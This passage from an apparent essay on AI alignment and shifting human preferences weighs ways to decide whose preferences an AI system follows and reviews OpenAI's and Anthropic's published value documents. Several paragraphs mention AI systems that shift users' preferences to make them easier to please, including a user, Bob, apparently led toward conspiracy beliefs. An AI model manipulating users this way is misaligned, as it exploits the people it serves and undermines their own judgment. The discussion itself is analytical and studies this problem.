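The best safeguard is probably a comparison group. A developer could keep some randomly chosen users on an older version and ask both groups the same questions. If both groups change equally, the new version probably isn't the cause. Velez and colleagues show that such an experiment is practical, although people in the two groups can still influence each other, and the older version has its own biases.

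### Whose preferences should count?

A developer who finds the cause of a change in preferences must still decide whether the AI system should follow it. One option is to keep following the values people endorsed before the system could influence them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. If the assistant refuses, it may be giving her exactly the help she wanted.

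Applied to a whole society, the same rule would preserve its mistakes, such as the support many Americans still gave in 1972 to a law against interracial marriage. A defender of the rule could reply that people should be free to revise their values, just not on impulse. For example, Alice's assistant could wait a day before lifting the ban. The delay would work well against cravings, but it would do little about gradual influence, because someone an assistant has slowly persuaded will still want the same thing the next day.

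Following current preferences respects people's right to change their minds, and spares developers from deciding which changes are legitimate. It seems the right default for small, reversible choices. However, it also rewards a system for making people easier to please, as happened to Bob. A developer could reduce that reward by using labels only from people who don't use the system. But advertisers and friends influence those people too, and some users want an AI system to change them, such as someone who uses a therapy chatbot to worry less about what other people think.

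The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target in 2004, coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Such a system would treat a change in preferences caused by better information differently from one caused by manipulation.

Nobody can observe what such people would want. Two developers could extrapolate the same person's values to opposite conclusions, and no data would show which was right. A supporter could reply that giving people accurate information and time to think, then seeing whether the new preference survives, is still a useful rough test. That seems worth doing for large changes, though a committed conspiracy theorist may reject the information.

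The ProgressGym experiments described earlier aim at progress alignment, which means learning from history how moral views improve. Two of the three tests give higher scores for matching the values of later centuries, which treats whatever came later as better, although Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. By that standard, a society that became less tolerant would have made progress, so a developer needs some reason besides the date to call a change an improvement.

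Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, instead of preferences, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards. The difference in roles could explain why Bob and Diana seem different despite having the same scores. People hire a personal trainer to push them when they don't feel like exercising, but they don't usually read a news feed in order to change their politics.

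Norms can go out of date too, negotiating new ones is slow, and powerful groups may get more of a say. But a written norm at least changes in public, so people can object to a revision in a way they can't with new weights in a reward model. Of these positions, this one seems the most useful for deciding what kinds of influence to allow, but it gives little guidance about a technology so new that nobody has agreed on its role.

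Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that because AI systems can't avoid affecting what people want, developers should govern how preferences develop. In their view, changes should be ones that people endorse on reflection and that don't result from manipulation. The first condition is weak by itself, because Bob the conspiracy theorist endorses what happened to him.

A system could also ask people what they want whenever its value model may be out of date. Suppose the model is normally wrong about a choice 5% of the time, and asking costs a tenth as much as a wrong choice. If the person's answer is always right, the system should ask when the chance of an error is above 10%. After an alarm, suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the preference has completely reversed. The chance of an error is now

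$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 23\%$$

so the system should ask. People who get too many questions may start approving everything without reading it, so the system should save its questions for choices that are costly or hard to undo. Asking works well when the developer doesn't know what people want now. It doesn't help when the trouble is how they came to want it, since the person who answers is the one the system may have influenced.

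### What developers do

Leading AI companies now publish documents describing the values they want their models to have. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026.

Both companies have consulted the public, though on a small scale. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft an experimental constitution in 2023, and OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world in 2025 and changed some parts of the Spec in response. Each consultation recorded opinion at only one time, so the companies would have to keep asking the same questions to detect a change.

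The October revision of the Spec deals with changing preferences mainly at the level of the individual user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new passage explains how past conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. The revision also adds guidance on human oversight and on supporting people's ability to choose for themselves. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec.

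In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version of the Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Alice's request for fast food would be a more useful example.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the revision to models becoming more capable and taking more consequential actions, not to a change in the public's values. Neither company seems to have published a rule for when a change in values should lead it to revise its document.

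A company could easily write a trigger, such as a promise to review its document whenever the share of people giving a particular answer to a fixed survey question moves by more than 5 points and stays there for a second year. Gallup's question about gay and lesbian relations would have triggered a review in 2024, once the 7-point fall described earlier had lasted a second year. The company would still have had to decide whether its models should follow the change.
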